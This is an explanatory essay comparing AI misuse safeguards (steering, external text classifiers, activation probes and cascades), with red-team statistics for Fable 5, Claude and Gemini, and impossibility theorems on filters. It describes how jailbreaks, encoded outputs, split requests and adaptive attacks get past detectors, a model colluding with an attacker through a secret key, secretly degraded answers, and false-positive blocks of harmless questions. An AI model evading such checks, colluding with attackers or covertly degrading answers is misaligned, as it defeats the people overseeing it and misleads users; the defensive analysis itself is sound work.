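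### What a visible block gives away, and to whom

A visible block lets a user catch a mistake. The day after the launch, the writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the software switched to the weaker model. The error was obvious, and a day later the question got a normal answer. Anthropic invited users to report such cases through its apps or an appeal form. If the safeguard had quietly made the answer worse, a user might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at biology.

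Blocks also help people interpret test results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a fallback, which probably explains the gap. An outside tester can make the same count from the API's responses, but with hidden steering they would have only the lower score.

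The provider can log every request it steers, and Anthropic's 0.03% estimate presumably came from something similar. But the log doesn't show which of those requests were harmless, and users can't appeal steering they don't know about. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate either, and Mowshowitz notes that many people on social media confidently claimed the true rate was far higher. In Mowshowitz's view, this suspicion did more damage than the safeguard. Making people worry about sabotage in 3% of their queries is worse than visibly downgrading 0.3% of them, even though 0.3% is ten times the share Anthropic meant to affect.

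The argument for hiding a safeguard is that attackers can learn from each visible verdict whether their latest wording worked. Anthropic had already met this problem when it tested self-assessment as a live block. To stay robust, a visible safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests, which means more false positives for harmless users. Mowshowitz accepts this argument but still thinks hidden degradation was the worse choice.

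Hiding the steering probably works less well against the people it targets than against everyone else. A rival laboratory can run the code it receives, measure whether training improves and compare the answer with another model's. A student who gets subtly bad advice about the same code has fewer ways to notice. Secrecy would protect more in subjects where checking an answer requires dangerous experiments, but a wrong answer there could also be dangerous.

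None of this is unique to steering. Anthropic's list also included prompt modification, which an operator with access only to text can use just as secretly. Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company's training suppresses some outputs without telling the user. Steering can also be visible. When it makes a model refuse, anyone can read the refusal, and the serving software could add a field to the response to show that steering was active. The operator therefore has to decide how visible an intervention should be, as well as whether it should act on text or activations.

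Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions, and to extend their published rules for a model to the whole system around it. Its concern goes beyond AI research because the same interventions could make a model less honest on a sensitive question or treat members of one political party differently, and a government could press a company to use them. Outsiders would find a pledge hard to verify, but it would give employees a clear standard to hold the company to.

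An operator who wants to deny attackers feedback can also flag an exchange silently and leave the answer unchanged. A reviewer acts on the account later, as Anthropic does with self-assessment. The attacker doesn't learn which prompt triggered the flag, and a user flagged by mistake still gets the model's best answer. But a harmful answer goes out before anyone acts, so this approach suits harms that build up over many requests better than harms that a single answer can cause.

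## Combining the methods and judging which is more robust

An operator who runs the protected model can use external text classifiers, probes and steering together. How much each one adds depends on how it fails under attack, and especially on whether it fails on the same requests as the others.

### Independence and access

A jailbreak gets the protected model to treat a harmful request as acceptable. An external text classifier has its own weights, so it may not make the same mistake, and the software can stop the answer regardless of what the protected model would have written next. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for robots. It calls for a guardrail that shares no parameters or training objectives with the model it monitors, that engineers can test and update separately, and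 that every command has to pass through. If the robot's planning model decides to put a hot pan on a wooden table, the guardrail should still be able to stop the arm. In a chat service, the serving software can block output in the same way, because all text passes through it before reaching the user.

Operators can also replace a classifier quickly. Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak in June 2026 that prompted US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). By 1 July, Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak with a new classifier rather than a new model. A probe is just as easy to replace, because training one doesn't change the protected model, but it works with only that model. When Anthropic offered bounties for breaking a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, it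 could reuse the text classifier but had to train another probe.

However, a guardrail may be only partly independent of the model it guards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers can share training data and design choices, so a guardrail built on one model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. An external classifier is also usually smaller than the protected model and may not understand a request that the larger model understands.

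Methods that use activations avoid that second problem because they work with what the protected model has already computed, and they add almost no computation. But an attacker who changes how the model represents a request also changes the evidence these methods rely on. Steering is particularly vulnerable to this. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activations along the refusal direction is above 6. A harmful request gives a component of 3, and steering adds 5, so the model refuses. If a jailbreak lowers the component to −1, steering raises it only to 4, and the model answers. Steering that always raised the component to at least 7 would restore the refusal, but it wouldn't stop an attack that works along some other direction. An external classifier's score doesn't depend on this component, although the attacker's wording may lower that score too.

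A probe trained on harm may work better than steering in such a case, since the model may still represent the request as harmful even when it no longer refuses. An operator has to test whether that representation survives a particular attack.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

The worry that a classifier understands less than the model it guards has a mathematical version. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider an operator who doesn't trust a language model and wants a filter to reject every prompt that would lead to a harmful answer. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

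- The operator can train the filter on real data and by sending queries to the model, but the filter has no full access to the model's architecture and weights when it is in use.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Harmless prompts come from a varied source, and the filter has to accept most of them. This rules out a filter that rejects everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

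Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the harmless ones. A filter that accepts 99% of the harmless prompts would therefore accept about 99% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts take about as long to produce as the harmless ones, so the attacker doesn't need unusual resources. The result depends on the model having more computing time than the filter, which lets it act on facts about a prompt that the filter doesn't have time to work out.

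Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key, even a filter with much more computing time than the model cannot detect the harmful prompts. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them face a similar barrier. Another theorem shows a limit on filters that read the answer as well as the prompt, even if they run for longer than the model. But it applies only where harm is itself hard to judge, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text.

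Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness exists, but accept that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Their main theorem doesn't establish how often the problem arises in models that companies train. They point out that contrived-looking flaws in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for instance, thieves stole over $60 million by using a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This history is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence about whether Claude or Gemini has the weakness.

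The theorem also leaves open what a filter as powerful as the model could do. Such a filter would roughly double the computation needed for every answer, and the operator would have to consider whether the filter itself was trustworthy. The theorem doesn't show that methods inside the model work, either. A probe uses far less computation than the model, but it reads the results of the model's own computation, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions and the proof doesn't rule it out.

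Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". Their proof shows only that one awkward model exists, which is too little to support that conclusion, at least for an operator willing to miss a small share of harmful requests. The proof still gives that operator a reason not to rely on a small prompt filter alone. The conclusion also conflicts with the advice of Kim and colleagues, who would keep a monitor away from the protected model's internal representations, unless the model explicitly exposes them, so that the monitor and the model don't fail together. An operator can act on both arguments by using a separate classifier and a probe.

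### The limits of judging meaning from text

In an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter can reliably judge what a text means, however much computing power it has. One of their arguments, about code, uses Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It follows that no filter can always tell whether a program is malicious. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they argue that the problem remains hard in practice, citing decades of work on detecting computer viruses.

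Their other impossibility result concerns encoded answers. If a model can apply any reversible code to its output, and the user may know how to decode it, then any harmless-looking answer could be a harmful one in code. A filter that must block every text some user might decode into something harmful can therefore only block everything or allow everything.

No real guardrail has to meet such a strict requirement, and real models make mistakes when they follow complicated encoding instructions. The result also concerns filters that judge the output without knowing the code, whereas an exchange classifier can often find the encoding instructions in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues argue that when a prompt contains program-like instructions, running the model may be the only way to learn what it will output. If so, that is a point in favour of probes, which measure the model while it runs.

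Probes don't help with another weakness that Glukhov and colleagues describe. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. Since each conversation really is harmless, its text and activations may contain no sign of the plan. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, which means limiting who has access and monitoring what each user does over time. Providers that keep records by account already do some of this.

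### Why two kinds of detector beat two of the same kind

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If they always miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. An operator choosing a second detector should therefore consider which attacks it misses as well as how many.

This makes the probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained a good partner for their classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, because the two ranked attacks less alike than two text classifiers did. To test such pairs, they took a weighted average of the two detectors' logits:

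z = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the two text classifiers together, even though that pair costs more to run. Combining the two text classifiers was only modestly better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weight α on the same attacks they tested on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. This matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

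A second text classifier might also be a good partner if it came from another developer, since Kim and colleagues' argument suggests that its mistakes might be more independent. The experiment did not test this, because both of its text classifiers came from Anthropic models.

### Anthropic's production cascade

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines the two kinds of detector in a cascade. A linear probe monitors every exchange while the model writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

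final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero (the threshold and logits here are invented). If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, so the answer continues despite the probe's moderately high score. If the probe gives 6 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, so the system refuses even though the classifier scored the exchange as harmless.

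Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores real requests without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. On a million exchanges, this means:

| Step | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| The probe scores the exchange | 1,000,000 |
| The text classifier scores it as well | 55,000 |
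| The system flags it | 500 |

The classifier therefore has to read only about one exchange in 18, and fewer than 1% of those it reads end in a flag.

The same arithmetic explains why a cascade that starts with a probe uses less compute than the earlier one, which used two text classifiers. In the earlier cascade, a classifier about a third of the size of the Haiku one read every exchange and passed on 10%. A million exchanges therefore took the equivalent of about 333,000 + 100,000 = 433,000 runs of the Haiku classifier. With a probe as the first stage, they take 55,000 runs plus a negligible amount of compute for the probe. That is 7.9 times less, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

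The probe's threshold has to be loose because the classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalated 98% of harmful exchanges and the combined score caught 97% of those, the system would catch 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, of harmful exchanges. Improving the classifier could not raise that above 98%.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four systems in the paper.

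One vulnerability is too few to show that the new cascade is harder to break than the text-only one, where red-teamers found five in 569,000 attempts. If the two were equally easy to break, there would be about an even chance of finding at most one of the six total vulnerabilities in the new system, given its share of the attempts. The original separate input and output classifiers had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If the new cascade were only as robust as those, it would still do this well by luck about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models. The saving in computation is much better established than any gain in robustness, and it may be just as valuable to an operator with a fixed budget.

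All of this tests only detection. The system doesn't change any activations, so the results don't show how well a steered model would have resisted the same red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues mention feeding classifier signals directly into the model's text generation, but only as an idea for future work.

### Probes and text classifiers on Gemini

Google's results are less encouraging. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested detectors on two sets of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers created the larger set, about 17,000 examples, by applying publicly known jailbreaks to their test prompts. For the smaller set of 431 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the requests, and an automatic check confirmed that the model's responses were still harmful. The last column below shows how often each detector flagged harmless questions about computer security,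 such as how a well-known breach happened.

| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading text | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading text | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
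| Same probe, highest single-token scores | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Attention probe, highest single-token scores | 0.8% | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |

The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than any of the text classifiers, but it missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. An operator who tested on only one of these two sets would have misjudged which detector is more robust. The attention probe that keeps the highest single-token scores flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, too many for use in a product, although it appears to handle both kinds of attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a classifier, missed a third of the rewritten attacks, even though it had written them itself.

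These figures don't contradict Anthropic's. The text classifiers here are prompted general-purpose models, whereas Anthropic trained its classifiers for the task. Google's probes read one layer and only the user's prompt, while Anthropic's read every layer and cover both the prompt and the answer. Harmful requests are also harder to tell from harmless ones in cybersecurity, since defenders and attackers often ask the same things.

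Neither set included adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps changing a prompt until it gets past a particular detector. The researchers write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who found that attackers who know how a defence works can bypass most existing guardrails.

Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone. The software accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. Only prompts between the two go to a Gemini model, whose verdict replaces the probe's. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but the probe's mistakes go uncorrected when the score falls outside the thresholds. Anthropic's system refuses an exchange only after the classifier has scored it. In both cascades, a low score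 from the probe ends the check.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the Gemini model. They sort the prompts by the probe's score and reassign them to the probe from either end of the list, each time choosing the end where saving a Gemini call adds less error. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share made the results worse because Flash then misclassified prompts that the probe had classified correctly. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

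The best setting also depends on how the operator weighs different errors. Google's measure gives the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a miss rate. An operator who worries more about missed attacks would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different detector.

### Fable 5's cybersecurity screening under attack

At its launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 used a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe screened all traffic and passed suspicious conversations to a trained text classifier. The system then used both outputs to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, on versions altered to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and on attacks that its automated red-teamers kept generating. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because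 these make large-scale abuse possible.

The system sometimes took many turns to recognise what was happening. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in browser software, the system flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. That is early enough to prevent most of a long task, but by then the model may already have done some work useful to an attacker.

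Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to complete short offensive tasks. It could take up to 400 turns and go back to try something else after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under their standard safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. In a public bug bounty on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for individual tasks and no universal one. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so the bounty was easier to withstand than a determined real attack.

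Two other outside tests had very different results. One partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own method and had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a complete one. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 came out, and it warned against using the time taken as a measure of relative robustness. Even so, the contrast shows that testing a model with published jailbreaks can reveal little about its resistance to new ones.

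Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. On this view, responding quickly matters as much as the classifier's original strength, which is another argument for safeguards that an operator can retrain separately from the model.

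It is harder to agree on when someone has broken a safeguard. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Anthropic has pointed out that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed a framework. Until developers adopt a common one, outsiders will struggle to interpret claims like Anthropic's that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

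These tests measured the complete system, so they don't show how much of the protection came from the probe, the text classifier or the model's own training.

### Where steering fits in

Neither Anthropic nor Google tested a steered model in these experiments. Guan and colleagues came closer to comparing the methods directly, since blocking flagged answers stopped most of the jailbreaks that steering had missed. But the attackers used one known jailbreak and didn't adapt it to the detector. AlphaSteer stopped nearly all jailbreaks without a separate blocking step, but its paper compares it with other changes to activations and weights rather than with an external classifier.

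When the same detector can trigger either blocking or steering, a reliable block stops at least as many attacks. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of attacks, and steering then produces a refusal in 90% of those cases. Conditional steering stops 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of attacks, while a reliable block stops all 95%. Steering would match the block only if it never failed. It may still be better for harmless requests that trigger the detector, since a student whose question is flagged by mistake might get a cautious but useful answer instead of a block notice.

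This argument doesn't apply to constant steering, AlphaSteer's matrix or activation capping, which don't need a detector to trigger them. To compare those with an external classifier, researchers would have to use the same protected model, set each safeguard to refuse the same share of harmless requests, and let red-teamers adapt their attacks to each one. They would also have to check whether steering had made the model less capable, because a safeguard that makes every answer worse can look robust by making the harmful ones useless.
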